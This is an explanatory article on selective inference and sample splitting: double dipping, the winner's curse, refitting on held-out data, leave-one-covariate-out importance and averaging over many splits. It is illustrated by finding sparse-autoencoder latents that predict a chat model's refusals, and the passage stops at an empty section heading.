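# Data splitting and valid confidence intervals for features inside neural networks

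## Why is it misleading to test predictors on the data that picked them?

Selective inference is the part of statistics that deals with questions an analyst picked by looking at the data. Textbook confidence intervals and p-values assume that the analyst chose the question before looking. Someone who searches thousands of candidate predictors, keeps the few that track an outcome best, and tests them on the same data breaks this assumption, and the results come out too favourable. Statisticians call this double dipping. Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026), in *Inference conditional on selection*, trace complaints about it to the 1940s and quote the statistician Leo Breiman, who in 1992 called it "a quiet scandal in the statistical community".

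Researchers now do this kind of search on neural networks. They search a language model for internal quantities that correlate with some behaviour, and there can be tens of thousands of candidates.

### Which latents predict a refusal?

Suppose a researcher wants to know what inside a chat model predicts that it will refuse a request. While the model processes a prompt, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, at each layer. To make these easier to interpret, researchers often use a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite activations as sums of a few directions from a large learned set, called the dictionary. Each entry in the dictionary is a latent, and its value on a prompt measures how strongly that direction is present. Researchers can use existing dictionaries instead of training their own. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) released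 dictionaries for every layer of two of Google's open models.

16,384 latents is an ordinary size for a dictionary. It is the smallest size used in the Gemma experiments in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026), and *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) reports widths of about 16,000 and 262,000 in the suite for the newer Gemma 3 models.

Suppose the researcher runs 1,000 prompts, notes whether the model refused each one, and records the value of all 16,384 latents just before each reply begins. The researcher then fits a probe, which is a simple regression or classifier that predicts a label (here, refused or not) from activations or latents. An ordinary regression on all the latents has no unique solution because there are more latents than prompts, so researchers usually rank the latents and keep a handful. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There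 Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, ranked latents by how much more often they fired on harmful prompts that the model refused than on harmless prompts that it answered, and kept the top ten.

A regression on ten such latents has the form

refusal = b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + b₁₀x₁₀ + error,

where each x is the value of a latent and each b is a regression coefficient: the change in predicted refusal when that latent rises by one unit and the other nine stay put. The phrase about the other nine matters. Fithian, Sun and Taylor (2014), in *Optimal Inference After Model Selection*, point out that the effect of IQ on salary and the effect of IQ on salary after adjusting for years of education are different questions, both sensible. A latent's coefficient likewise depends on which other latents are in the regression.

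Each coefficient estimate has a standard error, which measures how much the estimate would vary from one sample of prompts to the next. Dividing the estimate by its standard error gives a z-score. A 90% confidence interval runs from 1.645 standard errors below the estimate to 1.645 above it. The interval's coverage is the probability, over repeated samples, that it contains the quantity being estimated. If the analyst chose the latent before seeing the data and the usual assumptions hold, coverage is 90%.

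When many latents are tested, errors also need to be measured across all the tests. The familywise error rate is the probability of at least one false positive among them. The false discovery rate is the expected share of false positives among the predictors declared real. A researcher who publishes a list of 100 latents and can tolerate five false positives cares about the false discovery rate. If even one false positive would be unacceptable, the researcher needs the familywise rate.

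### What the best of 16,384 null results looks like

If no latent has anything to do with refusal, each z-score is a random draw from the standard normal distribution and has a 5% chance of falling beyond ±1.96. About 820 of the 16,384 latents will then look "significant" by chance. If the draws are also independent, the probability that all of them stay within ±t is P(|Z| ≤ t) raised to the power 16,384, which equals one half at t ≈ 4.1. The top latent therefore scores above 4.1 in absolute value in half of all such experiments, while a latent named in advance would do so about four times in 100,000. The ordinary 90% interval around a score of 4.1 looks decisive because it lies roughly 2.5 to 5.7 standard errors away from zero.

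The median grows slowly with dictionary size, rising to about 4.7 with 262,000 latents. Overlap between real latents lowers it, but even if the 16,384 latents behaved like only 1,000 independent ones, the median would still be about 3.4.

Fan, Shao and Zhou (2015), in *Are Discoveries Spurious?*, derived the same result for correlations. They assumed p predictors that are uncorrelated with each other and unrelated to the outcome. In large samples, the sample size times the square of the best correlation is then distributed approximately like the largest of the squares of p standard normal draws. For the best combination of s predictors, it is distributed like the sum of the s largest squares. With 1,000 prompts, the top null latent would correlate with refusal at about 0.13. The ten best together would reach about 0.37, although the formula is only a rough guide at that sample size.

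Fan and colleagues give a real example with 90 people and 47,292 gene-expression measurements as predictors. The lasso, a regression method that sets most coefficients to exactly zero, kept 25 of them, and an ordinary regression on those 25 gave fitted values that correlated with the outcome at 0.92. Fan and colleagues argue that this correlation means little until it is compared with the best fit that 25 of the predictors could reach if the outcome were unrelated to all 47,292. The problem also arises with far fewer predictors. *Model selection bias and Freedman's paradox* (2010) describes David Freedman's 1983 demonstration that completely unrelated variables often come out as highly "significant" when there are about as many variables as data points.

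The best-known case is a 2009 neuroscience study in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found spots in the scan that predicted the emotions in the pictures. They had tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the exercise on BERT, an older language model, with randomly set weights. Across 300 film-review sentences, some components of this untrained network correlated with positive or negative sentiment at p < 0.05. The paper treats this as the easy case because a standard correction for multiple comparisons should remove these correlations.

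The simplest correction for multiple testing, Bonferroni's, divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. For 16,384 latents, this raises the 5% threshold from 1.96 to about 4.67 standard errors, and most selected latents that have no real effect then fail the test. However, the correction doesn't change the estimates, which are also biased.

### The winner's curse

A latent can rank first because it predicts refusal or because noise in this sample of prompts raised its score. Usually both contribute. Picking the top latent therefore favours scores inflated by noise, so the winner's estimate is too high on average, a bias called the winner's curse. Zrnic and Fithian note in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024) that the bias is worst when many candidates are close to first place.

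Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, distinguish two meanings of the term. The first is the error of the winner's estimate relative to the winner's own true value, and the second is its error relative to the true value of the candidate that is actually best. These errors differ by the regret, which is the value lost by picking the wrong candidate. The first error is the relevant one when reporting the coefficient of a particular latent, and it also determines whether the confidence interval covers that latent's true value.

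Neufeld and colleagues simulated three kinds of search, with 2,000 datasets for each level of signal, and counted how often the ordinary 90% interval contained the quantity that the data had selected. In the winner example, the analyst has one noisy measurement of each of 100 candidates and reports the largest. In the tree example, an algorithm splits 200 observations into two groups on one of 20 variables, and the analyst reports the higher of the two group means. In the clustering example, an algorithm sorts 200 observations into two clusters, and the analyst reports how much the clusters differ on one variable.

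| What the data selected | No signal | Medium signal | Strong signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest of 100 measurements | 0.85% | 77.9% | 88.8% |
| Higher group of a tree split | 35.8% | 88.7% | 91.0% |
| Difference between two clusters | 37.0% | 85.8% | 90.6% |

The figure of 0.85% can be checked by hand. With no signal, every true value is zero, so the interval covers the true value only if the largest of the 100 measurements is below 1.645. Each measurement has a 95% chance of being below 1.645, so the chance that all 100 are is 0.95 to the power 100, or about 0.6%. With 16,384 candidates, the probability is practically zero.

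Coverage in the right-hand column is surprisingly good. In the winner example, "strong" means that one candidate has a true value of 7 and the other 99 have a true value of zero, with noise of standard deviation 1. The strong candidate comes top in practically every dataset, so the analyst might as well have named it in advance, and there is almost no selection bias to correct. When its true value is 3.5, a null candidate sometimes comes top by luck, and coverage drops to 77.9%.

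In the refusal case, the bias from reusing the data affects some latents more than others. A latent with a z-score of 30 did not score that high by chance, and a naive interval for it will be nearly right. Naive intervals are less trustworthy for latents with scores of 4 or 5, where a real but modest predictor looks the same as the highest-scoring noise. Those are also the latents for which people would want a confidence interval.

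### Right on average, or right about this latent?

The percentages in the table are averages over all the datasets. Neufeld and colleagues call this unconditional coverage, meaning the probability that the interval contains the selected quantity, whichever one that is. Conditional coverage is stricter. For every candidate k, it requires the interval to contain k's true value in at least 90% of the datasets where k is selected. Conditional coverage implies unconditional coverage, because an average of numbers that are all at least 90% is also at least 90%, but the converse is false.

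Their example uses Bonferroni intervals, which are wide enough to cover all the candidates' true values at once with probability 90%. When they do, they also cover the winner's true value, whichever candidate wins. One candidate has a true value of 4 and the rest have zero. Over all datasets, the Bonferroni interval covered the winner's true value 98.3% of the time. Coverage was 100% after rounding when the right candidate won, but 81.1% when a wrong one won. This implies that a wrong candidate won in roughly 9% of the datasets, too few for the lower coverage to reduce the overall figure much. Ordinary 90% intervals had 85.2% coverage overall and 0% when a wrong candidate won. A candidate with a true value of zero has to score very high to beat one with a true value of 4, and an ordinary interval around such a score is too narrow to include zero.

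Statisticians disagree about which guarantee to ask for. Neufeld and colleagues want one that holds conditional on what was selected. In their illustration, a government adopts the programme that did best in a trial. With Bonferroni intervals, it is overconfident about the programme's effect precisely when it has adopted the wrong one. Fithian and colleagues state the principle as "The answer must be valid, given that the question was asked." They imagine scientists who look only at effects with a z-score beyond 1 and then run an ordinary 5% test. Across all null effects, the chance of a false rejection is still 5%, but among those that get tested it is about 16%. Reducing that rate to 5% requires raising the z-score threshold from 1.96 to 2.41. *"Post" Pre-Analysis Plans* (2025) gives the related reason that people report or act on such estimates only in some states of the world, while an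 average over all states includes many that no reader will see.

Goeman and Solari (2022), in *On Selecting and Conditioning in Multiple Testing and Selective Inference*, argue for unconditional procedures. A procedure that controls its error rate conditionally also controls it on average, so if average control is enough, an unconditional procedure can make every rejection the conditional one makes, and possibly more. In one simulation, they tested 100 null hypotheses, of which up to ten were false (real effects). A conditional test of the top result lost power as the number of real effects grew, because the top result was then only slightly ahead of the second, and a small lead is weak evidence after conditioning on being first. The standard unconditional method for controlling the false discovery rate made the most rejections on average. However, if all the other p-values are close to 1,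 the conditional test can reject where the unconditional one does not.

The other objection to conditional coverage is that it can require very wide intervals. *Selective and marginal selective inference for exceptional groups* (2025) proves that when a group is selected because its measurement is the largest, any interval with guaranteed conditional coverage has infinite expected width. For this reason, Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2024), in *Inference on Winners*, offer both conditional and unconditional intervals, including hybrids for people who need validity only on average over the targets that might have been selected. Neufeld and colleagues concede that requiring conditional coverage can leave almost no power, and that the weaker guarantee is then more realistic.

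Whether a claim needs conditional coverage seems to depend on what the claim is about. *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity* (2026) contrasts a claim about drug A, which someone is studying because it won a trial, with a claim about whether the winning treatment's effect has changed, whichever treatment that is. The claim about drug A needs conditional coverage, and the other may not. "Latent 9,041 predicts refusal" is like the claim about drug A. Readers will look that latent up, name it and perhaps build a monitor on it, so a guarantee that holds only on average over the latents that might have won is little use to them. An average guarantee could be enough for a claim about how well a ranking method's top pick usually predicts refusal. For claims about a named latent, conditional coverage adds the most width to the interval when the same prompts are used for both the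 ranking and the interval. The simplest way to avoid that extra width is to estimate the coefficient on prompts that were not used in the ranking.

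## What does selecting on one half and refitting on the other guarantee?

Sample splitting means choosing the predictors on one part of the data and estimating their coefficients on the rest. *Bootstrapping and Sample Splitting For High-Dimensional, Assumption-Free Inference* (Rinaldo, Wasserman and colleagues, 2018) traces the idea back to at least 1969 and quotes G. Barnard, who in 1974 thought it perhaps "one of the most seriously neglected ideas in statistics".

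In 1975, David Cox worked out how much power the method loses in a simple case. *A note on data splitting with e-values* (Vovk, 2020) restates his result. An analyst has several groups of measurements, and at most one group has a true mean above zero. The analyst uses part of each group's measurements to find the group with the highest average, then runs an ordinary one-sided test on that group's remaining measurements. Cox counted a success when the analyst picked the right group and the test was significant. The table shows the results for ten groups, a 1% test, and a true mean four standard errors above zero, where the standard error is based on all of the group's data. The last column gives Cox's figures, and the two middle columns follow from his formula.

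| Share used for selection | Picks the right group | Passes the test, if picked | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 89% | 54% |
| 40% | 82% | 78% | 64% |
| 60% | 92% | 58% | 53% |

A test that uses all the data and corrects for the search over ten groups succeeds 82% of the time. Cox put the efficiency of splitting at about 80%, which Vovk calls "quite high" for a method that lets the analyst explore freely.

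Regression is more complicated than Cox's case because the choice of predictors also changes what each coefficient means. Rinaldo and colleagues analysed splitting for regression without assuming a linear true relationship or a particular method of selecting predictors.

### The procedure

For the refusal example, with 1,000 prompts and 16,384 latents, the steps are:

1. Divide the prompts at random into a selection half and an estimation half of 500 each.
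2. Choose latents using only the selection half, by any method, and write down the final list. Suppose it has ten latents.
3. On the estimation half, run an ordinary least-squares regression of refusal on those ten latents. This is the refit.
4. For each coefficient, report the estimate plus or minus 1.645 standard errors, using the robust standard error described below.

Each interval then has about 90% coverage. For all ten intervals to be right at once with 90% probability, a Bonferroni correction raises the multiplier from 1.645 to 2.58. The correction is for ten latents, not 16,384, because only those ten are refitted on the estimation half.

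### Why the selection method doesn't matter

The proof is short. Suppose the contents of the selection half are fixed. The selected set is then fixed too, and so are the coefficients to be estimated. The estimation half is independent of the selection half, so its distribution is the same as it would be if nobody had selected anything. The refit is therefore an ordinary regression on predictors named in advance. In symbols, if the selection half d leads to the set s, then

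P(interval contains β_S, given selection half = d) = P(interval for β_s contains β_s) ≥ 90%,

where β_S stands for the coefficient of a latent in the selected set S. Many different selection halves lead to the same set s. Coverage is at least 90% for each of them, so it is at least 90% on average over them, which is conditional coverage given that the analyst selected s.

This argument holds no matter how the analyst got from d to s. Neufeld and colleagues point out that the selection can be an ad hoc exploration that nobody recorded. A researcher could run three ranking methods, read the prompts on which each latent fires, drop a latent that looks like an artefact, and start again. Methods that select and test on the same data by conditioning on the selection don't allow this kind of exploration, because they need a formal description of the selection procedure.

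The argument needs the two halves to be independent, which is doubtful if many prompts are variants of one template. It also needs several observations that are informative about the same quantity. Neufeld and colleagues note that splitting is useless when there is only one measurement per candidate, because the held-out data contain no information about the selected candidate.

When features are selected on one half of the data and the model is refitted on the other, the classical interval has the same coverage as if the features had been fixed in advance. *Possibilistic Inferential Models for Post-Selection Inference in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (Lin, 2025) gives a version of this result that is exact at any sample size. If the linear model holds on the estimation half with normal noise of constant variance, the usual t-interval has its stated coverage for every selector that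 uses only the selection half. A yes-or-no outcome such as refusal doesn't have normal noise, so coverage is only approximate and improves with the number of prompts.

### The projection coefficient

The true chance of refusal is unlikely to be a linear function of ten latents. The refit still estimates something definite, namely the coefficients of the best linear approximation to refusal that those ten latents allow. Rinaldo and colleagues call these projection parameters, and a single one is a projection coefficient. With all variables centred at zero, the formula is

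β_S = Σ_S⁻¹ α_S, where Σ_S = E[X_S X_Sᵀ] and α_S = E[X_S Y].

Here X_S is the vector of selected latents, Y is the response, Σ_S is the covariance matrix of X_S, and α_S is the vector of covariances between X_S and Y. The refit replaces both expectations with averages over the estimation half.

Buja, Berk and colleagues (2014) show in *Models as Approximations, Part I* that when the true relationship is curved, the slope of the best straight line depends on where the predictors lie. For example, if y is exactly x², the best line has slope 1 when x is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and slope 3 when x is spread evenly between 1 and 2. Likewise, a latent's coefficient can differ between two collections of prompts even though the model is the same.

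A curve also adds sampling error. Different samples of x give different best-fitting lines, even if y has no noise at all. The textbook standard error ignores this, and it assumes that the noise is equally large everywhere. The robust or "sandwich" standard error makes neither assumption. It comes from the variance formula

Σ_S⁻¹ E[e² X_S X_Sᵀ] Σ_S⁻¹ / n,

where e = Y − β_SᵀX_S is the error of the linear approximation and n is the size of the estimation half. In practice, the analyst replaces the expectations with averages and e with the residuals from the refit. Gao and Ding (2026), in *Misspecified regressions with mixed regressors*, confirm that this estimate converges to the right variance when the predictors are random draws, even if the linear model is wrong. If the analyst instead treats the observed predictor values as fixed, the estimate tends to be too large, so the intervals are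 too wide rather than too narrow. Bühlmann and van de Geer (2015), in *High-dimensional inference in misspecified linear models*, make the same point about splitting specifically: with random predictors and a wrong model, the refit still needs a robust variance.

The textbook and robust standard errors can differ greatly for latents that rarely fire. Suppose a latent takes the value 1 on 25 of the 500 prompts and 0 on the others, and that the refusal rate is 50% when it fires and 2% when it doesn't. The coefficient is 0.48. The textbook standard error is about 0.036, because it pools the 25 prompts on which refusal varies a lot with 475 on which it hardly varies. The robust standard error is about 0.100, nearly three times as large.

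Buja and colleagues found smaller gaps in a regression on data from a homelessness study of 505 Los Angeles census tracts. For the percentage of industrial buildings, the robust standard error was 1.84 times the textbook one, and the t-value fell from 2.82 to 1.53. For median income, the ratio was 0.58, so the textbook error isn't always too small.

### A valid interval for a latent with no effect of its own

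A latent's coefficient depends on which other latents are in the regression. Kuchibhotla, Brown and colleagues (2018) stress in *Valid Post-selection Inference in Assumption-lean Linear Regression* that this is generally true in the population as well as in the sample, except when the predictors are uncorrelated. The selected set therefore determines which population coefficient the interval is meant to cover.

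Suppose latents A and B each have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8. The response is A plus independent noise. The full-model coefficients, meaning those in the correct regression on all candidates, are therefore 1 for A and 0 for B.

If the selector keeps both latents, then

Σ_S = [1, 0.8; 0.8, 1] and α_S = (1, 0.8), so β_S = (1, 0).

If it keeps only B, Σ_S is 1 and α_S is the covariance of B with the response, which is 0.8. The projection coefficient of B is therefore 0.8.

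Even a well-designed selector can make this mistake. Suppose the noise has standard deviation 5, so that latent A has a z-score of about 4.5 on 500 prompts. If the latents and the noise are normally distributed, B correlates with the response more strongly than A in roughly 8% of selection halves, and a selector that keeps the top latent then keeps B. The refit gives B a 90% interval that typically runs from about 0.43 to 1.17. The interval is valid because B predicts the response with a slope of 0.8 when A is not in the regression. More data in the estimation half would only narrow the interval around 0.8.

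The example also limits Lin's result, which concerns coefficients in the true linear model, to cases where the selected predictors are enough to make that model correct. Rasines and Young (2021), in *Splitting strategies for post-selection inference*, note that projection coefficients equal the true ones when the response is linear in the selected predictors. The response is linear in them if the full linear model is correct and selection has kept every predictor with a non-zero coefficient. Splitting doesn't provide sure screening, the property that selection keeps all of these predictors with probability tending to one.

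Some statisticians call the projection coefficient the partial target and the full-model coefficient the full target. Rasines and Young point out that the full target is not identifiable when there are more predictors than observations, as in the refusal example. Estimating it then requires a further assumption, usually that most coefficients are zero. The projection coefficient needs no such assumption, but it describes only how the outcome relates to the selected predictors. Gao and Ding repeat David Freedman's warning that a robust standard error doesn't help if the coefficient itself has no useful meaning. Latent B's projection coefficient is useful for predicting refusals from B alone, but it would mislead someone looking for the latents that refusal depends on.

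### Leaving one latent out

Rinaldo and colleagues think that statisticians focus on regression coefficients mainly out of habit, from thinking about cases where the linear model is true. They propose measuring how much worse the predictions get when one predictor is unavailable. They call this LOCO, for "leave out covariate". For a selected latent j, the steps are:

1. On the selection half, select latents and fit a prediction rule.
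2. Remove latent j from the candidates and repeat the whole selection and fitting on the selection half. The new set may include a latent that was not in the old one.
3. For each prompt in the estimation half, take the absolute error of the rule without j and subtract the absolute error of the original rule.
4. Average these differences over the estimation half.

The average difference estimates the expected loss of accuracy on new prompts. Both prediction rules are fixed before the estimation half is used, so the differences are independent and the usual confidence interval for a mean applies. This doesn't require inverting a matrix or assuming a linear model. For their proofs, Rinaldo and colleagues also cap the predictions and add a little random noise to the differences, which makes the intervals slightly wider.

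Another version of the interval uses the median difference. Its coverage guarantee holds for any sample size and any data distribution. With 500 prompts in the estimation half and ten latents, each latent's interval runs from its 214th to its 286th smallest difference, and the probability that all ten intervals contain their true medians is at least 90%. However, if a latent fires on few prompts, the median can be close to zero even when the latent greatly improves the predictions on those prompts.

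LOCO scores latents A and B differently than a regression coefficient does. Suppose the noise has standard deviation 1, everything is normally distributed, and the selector keeps one latent. If it keeps B, removing B makes it pick A instead, and the average error falls by about 0.13. B therefore gets a negative score, which shows that it was the wrong choice. If the selector keeps A, removing A makes it pick B, and the error rises by about 0.13, compared with 0.33 if B were not available. LOCO therefore understates the importance of a latent that has a close substitute, and two nearly identical latents would both score close to zero. It measures how much worse the whole selection procedure does without a latent, which is useful for deciding whether a monitor needs that latent.

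### The bootstrap, and how accurate the intervals are

Rinaldo and colleagues also offer an alternative to the robust formula, the bootstrap, which estimates sampling error by drawing new samples from the data. The analyst keeps the selected set fixed and draws 500 prompts with replacement from the estimation half, keeping each prompt's latent values and refusal label together. The analyst then refits the regression, records the largest absolute change in any of the ten coefficients from its original estimate, and repeats the process many times. The 90th percentile of these largest changes is the margin on either side of every original estimate. The ten intervals then all contain their target coefficients with probability about 90%, without a Bonferroni correction. Because every coefficient gets the same margin, this version is best suited to latents on similar scales. A second version gives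 each coefficient its own margin.

The bootstrap should resample whole prompts, because another common version, which keeps the predictors in place and shuffles the residuals, is valid only if the true relationship is linear. Buja and colleagues show that the sandwich formula is a limiting case of the whole-prompt bootstrap, and the two gave nearly the same standard errors in the Los Angeles data.

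Both methods are approximate, and the approximation can be poor in small samples. Rinaldo and colleagues simulated data with 50 candidate predictors and a partly non-linear response, selected predictors with the lasso, and aimed for 95% coverage. In small samples, the intervals for the projection coefficients had joint coverage of only 80–90%, but coverage rose to the target as the sample grew. The LOCO intervals were accurate even in small samples.

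Rinaldo and colleagues' theory shows the same contrast. For projection coefficients, their bound on the coverage error shrinks to zero only if the number of selected predictors grows more slowly than the fifth root of the sample size. The bound also gets worse when selected predictors are nearly collinear, as two latents for similar concepts might be. They don't know whether the bound can be tightened, and a small, fixed number of predictors is a much easier case. Even so, the bound is a reason to refit on a few distinct latents rather than a hundred overlapping ones.

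### What splitting costs

Estimating coefficients on half the prompts makes the standard errors about 1.41 times as large as they would be on all of them. Selection also gets worse with fewer prompts. In a simulation by Rinaldo and colleagues with 1,000 candidates, only one of which had a non-zero mean, picking the winner on half the data gave a worse estimate of the highest mean than picking it on all the data. They call this the inference-prediction trade-off. Splitting gives a more trustworthy interval for the selected candidate, but that candidate may be a worse one. Moving prompts from one half to the other improves either selection or estimation and makes the other worse, as in Cox's table.

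The other drawback is that the result depends on a random split. Cox himself objected that two investigators could analyse the same data by the same method and get different answers. Vovk simulated Cox's setting and split each dataset 100 times. When the effect was very strong, most splits gave p-values below 1%. When it was moderate, significance depended heavily on the split.

In regression, the split can change which coefficients an analyst reports intervals for, as well as the intervals themselves. One analyst's selection half might lead to latent A and another's to latent B. Rasines and Young accept this criticism but reply that selecting on the full data is also partly arbitrary, since someone has to choose the selection rule and many rules include random steps.

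Kuchibhotla and colleagues are more worried that analysts will misuse the freedom to choose a split. Someone who tries several splits and reports the one with the most pleasing result brings back the selection bias that splitting was meant to remove. Yet they also suggest that running only one split could be irresponsible, because the analyst would never learn whether the selection was stable. They expect it often won't be, since most regressions have many sets of predictors that perform almost equally well. Fixing the random seed in advance prevents the analyst from choosing a split for its result, but the result still depends on that seed.

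In 2018, Rinaldo and colleagues considered combining the results of many splits as a remedy, but they did not see how to do it because each split estimates the coefficients of a different selected set.

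## How are estimates from many splits combined into one interval?

Averaging a latent's coefficients over many splits makes sense only if they all estimate the same quantity. *Estimation and Inference for High Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (Fei and Li, 2021) gives conditions under which they do, along with a confidence interval for the average. The method extends one that Fei, Zhu, Banerjee and Li published in 2019 for linear regression, which needed a selector that finds exactly the right predictors. The 2021 version allows extra predictors in the selected set and also handles yes-or-no outcomes and counts.

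### The estimator

For 1,000 prompts and 16,384 latents, the steps are:

1. Divide the prompts at random into a selection half and an estimation half.
2. Choose a small set S of latents on the selection half.
3. For every latent j, including those not in S, regress refusal on S plus j in the estimation half. Record the coefficient of j.
4. Repeat steps 1–3 for B random splits, and average the B coefficients of each latent.

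The final estimate for latent j is β̂_j = (1/B) Σ_b β̃_j^b, where β̃_j^b is the latent's coefficient from split b. With B = 1,000 splits, this takes about 16 million regressions, but each is small. For refusal, they would be logistic regressions, which model the logarithm of the odds of refusal as a linear function of the latents.

Step 3 gives the splits a common target. Suppose S contains every latent with a non-zero full-model coefficient. The regression on S plus j is then a correct model with a few unnecessary latents, and j's coefficient in it equals its full-model coefficient, which is zero if j has no effect of its own. Another split may select a different S, but the target is the same as long as that S also contains every latent with a non-zero full-model coefficient.

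### The variance of the average

The B estimates come from the same 1,000 prompts. Treating them as independent would give a standard error that shrinks to zero as B grows. Fei and Li instead use the infinitesimal jackknife, which measures how much the estimate depends on each prompt. Let J_bi be 1 if prompt i is in the estimation half of split b and 0 otherwise, and let J̄_i be the average of J_bi over the splits. The covariance between the prompt's presence and the estimate is

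cov_ij = (1/B) Σ_b (J_bi − J̄_i)(β̃_j^b − β̂_j),

and the variance estimate is

V_j = [n(n − 1)/(n − n₁)²] Σ_i cov_ij²,

where n is the number of prompts and n₁ is the size of the estimation half.

When the halves are equal, V_j is about a quarter of the sum of squared differences, with one difference for each prompt. The difference for prompt i is the average coefficient over the splits that have prompt i in the estimation half, minus the average over the other splits. If the estimate were a plain average of n numbers, the formula would give the textbook variance of a mean, provided there were enough splits. The formula also includes variation from the selection step, because every prompt outside the estimation half is in the selection half.

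With a finite number of splits, each covariance contains some random error. Squaring makes these errors positive and summing over prompts adds them up, so V_j comes out too large. Fei and Li subtract the expected excess:

V_j^B = V_j − (n/B²) [n₁/(n − n₁)] Σ_b (β̃_j^b − β̂_j)².

For a plain average with equal halves and as many splits as prompts, the uncorrected variance would be about twice the right value. Making this excess negligible requires the number of splits, B, to grow like n^1.5 without the correction, where n is the number of prompts (about 32,000 for 1,000 prompts), but B of order n is enough with it. The 90% interval is β̂_j ± 1.645 √(V_j^B).

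### What the theorem assumes

The interval rests on five main assumptions:

- **Correct model.** Given the predictors x, the outcome follows a generalised linear model with linear part xβ*. For refusal, this means that the log odds are exactly linear in the latents.
- **Bounded predictors.** |x_j| ≤ C for every j.
- **Eigenvalues bounded away from zero.** If Σ = E[xᵀx], with x written as a row that includes a constant, then 0 < c_min ≤ λ_min(Σ) < λ_max(Σ) ≤ c_max. No latent can be almost a linear combination of others.
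- **Sparsity.** The number of non-zero coefficients is at most K₁n^c for some c below 1/2, and so is the size of the selected set. The logarithm of the number of predictors must also be small relative to √n.
- **Sure screening.** If S* is the set of predictors with non-zero coefficients, P(S* ⊆ S) ≥ 1 − K₂ max(p, n)^(−1−c₂), where p is the number of predictors and c₂ is positive.

As n and B grow, √n(β̂_j − β*_j)/σ_j then approaches a standard normal distribution. The variance σ_j² is what an analyst who knew S* in advance would get by regressing on S* plus j with all n observations. In the limit, averaging over splits therefore recovers all the precision that a single split loses.

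The published theorem also requires partial orthogonality, meaning that the predictors in S* must be independent of all the others. The preprint, Fei and Li (2019), stated the theorem without this condition. Fei and Li call it technical and say that their method still works in simulations that violate it. But it is a strong condition for latents, since it rules out correlation between relevant and irrelevant ones. In *Covariance Regression with High-Dimensional Predictors*, He, Zou and Zhao (2024) adapt the method to study connections between brain regions. They consider full orthogonality impractical with so many predictors and assume instead that the relevant predictors are not too closely aligned with the irrelevant ones.

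Sure screening is the hardest assumption to defend. Fei and Li use a selector that ranks predictors by their individual association with the outcome. For sure screening, this selector needs a "beta-min" condition, which requires every non-zero coefficient to be larger than c₀n^(−κ) for some κ below 1/2. Standard errors shrink like n^(−1/2), so in large samples every real effect must be many standard errors from zero. Dezeure, Bühlmann and colleagues (2014), in *High-Dimensional Inference*, object that this assumes what a test is meant to find out, namely whether a coefficient is far enough from zero. They also consider exact screening unrealistic. One can instead make the weaker assumption that there is a gap between large and small coefficients and that few of the small ones are non-zero, but this is still an assumption about the unknown coefficients.

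### When the selector misses a real predictor

In the earlier two-latent example, where latent B has no effect of its own, the regression on S plus B estimates 0 for B if S contains latent A, and 0.8 if S omits A. Suppose the selector omits A in 10% of splits. The average estimate for B is then centred on 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, and adding more splits only brings it closer to 0.08.

Whether a bias of 0.08 matters depends on the standard error. With 1,000 prompts and noise of standard deviation 5, the standard error is about 0.26, and the bias lowers the coverage of a 90% interval only to about 88%. With 100,000 prompts and the same miss rate, the standard error is about 0.026 and coverage falls to roughly 8%. More prompts usually make misses rarer, but some selectors miss predictors for reasons unrelated to sample size. For example, a selector might drop one of each pair of near-duplicate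 latents at random.

This is why the theorem requires misses to be so rare. In Fei and Li's proof, the scaled error from misses is at most a constant times √n times the probability of a miss. With 1,000 prompts, √n times that probability is about 3.2 at a 10% miss rate and 0.002 at a miss rate of one in 16,384. Partial orthogonality would also remove the bias in this linear example, because omitting A cannot give B a non-zero coefficient if A and B are independent.

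Averaging makes the result more stable, but it also changes what the interval covers and which assumptions it needs. The interval from a single split covers a projection coefficient for any selector, even if the linear model is wrong. The averaged interval covers the full-model coefficient, but only if the linear model is correct and screening works. That coefficient is closer to what someone looking for the causes of refusal would want. If screening fails, the average estimates a mixture of projection coefficients, weighted by how often the selector chooses each set.

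### The simulations

Fei and Li compared their method with the decorrelated score test and the debiased lasso, which corrects for the bias that the lasso introduces by shrinking coefficients. They simulated yes-or-no outcomes with 200 observations and 300 predictors. Three predictors had coefficients of 2, −2 and 2, and the rest had coefficients of zero. The correlation between neighbouring predictors ranged from 0.25 to 0.75, and predictors further apart were less correlated. The table gives the range of power for the three predictors with nonzero coefficients and the average false positive rate for the others at a nominal 5%.

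| Method | Power at correlation 0.25 | False positives at 0.25 | Power at correlation 0.75 | False positives at 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting and averaging | 92–95% | 4.9% | 85–92% | 6.0% |
| Debiased lasso | 90–93% | 4.2% | 65–69% | 5.3% |
| Decorrelated score test | 79–89% | 17.7% | 44–84% | 40.0% |

Splitting and averaging did best when neighbours were highly correlated. However, the false-positive rate is an average over 297 irrelevant predictors, and only 18 of them had a correlation above 0.4 with a relevant one. If those 18 had false-positive rates of 20% and the others 5%, the average would still be only 5.9%. The table therefore can't show how well the method handles predictors like latent B.

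Other simulations suggest that moderate failures of screening can be harmless. In one with 300 observations and 400 predictors, five selectors kept a predictor with a coefficient of 0.4 in only 49–60% of splits, yet its 95% interval had 90–95% coverage. Failing to select this predictor did little harm because step 3 puts it into the regression anyway. Its estimate gets worse only when the selector misses other real predictors that correlate with it, and the selectors kept each of the other four real predictors in at least 90% of splits.

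A harder test had 500 predictors, of which 100 had real effects, 96 of them small. On average, the selector kept a predictor with a small effect in 6% of splits, so it must have missed some real predictors in practically every split. Average coverage for the small effects was still 94%. But the standard errors were about 0.29 and the small effects were at most 0.5 in magnitude, so the intervals were wide enough to cover the true values even with considerable bias. Fei and Li treat this result as preliminary and list the sparsity assumption as an open problem.

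They also varied the sizes of the two parts. With 500 observations and 1,000 predictors, equal halves gave the smallest average error. They expect the best proportion to vary with the selection method and the number of real predictors, since the selection part only has to be large enough for screening to work.

### The lung-cancer study

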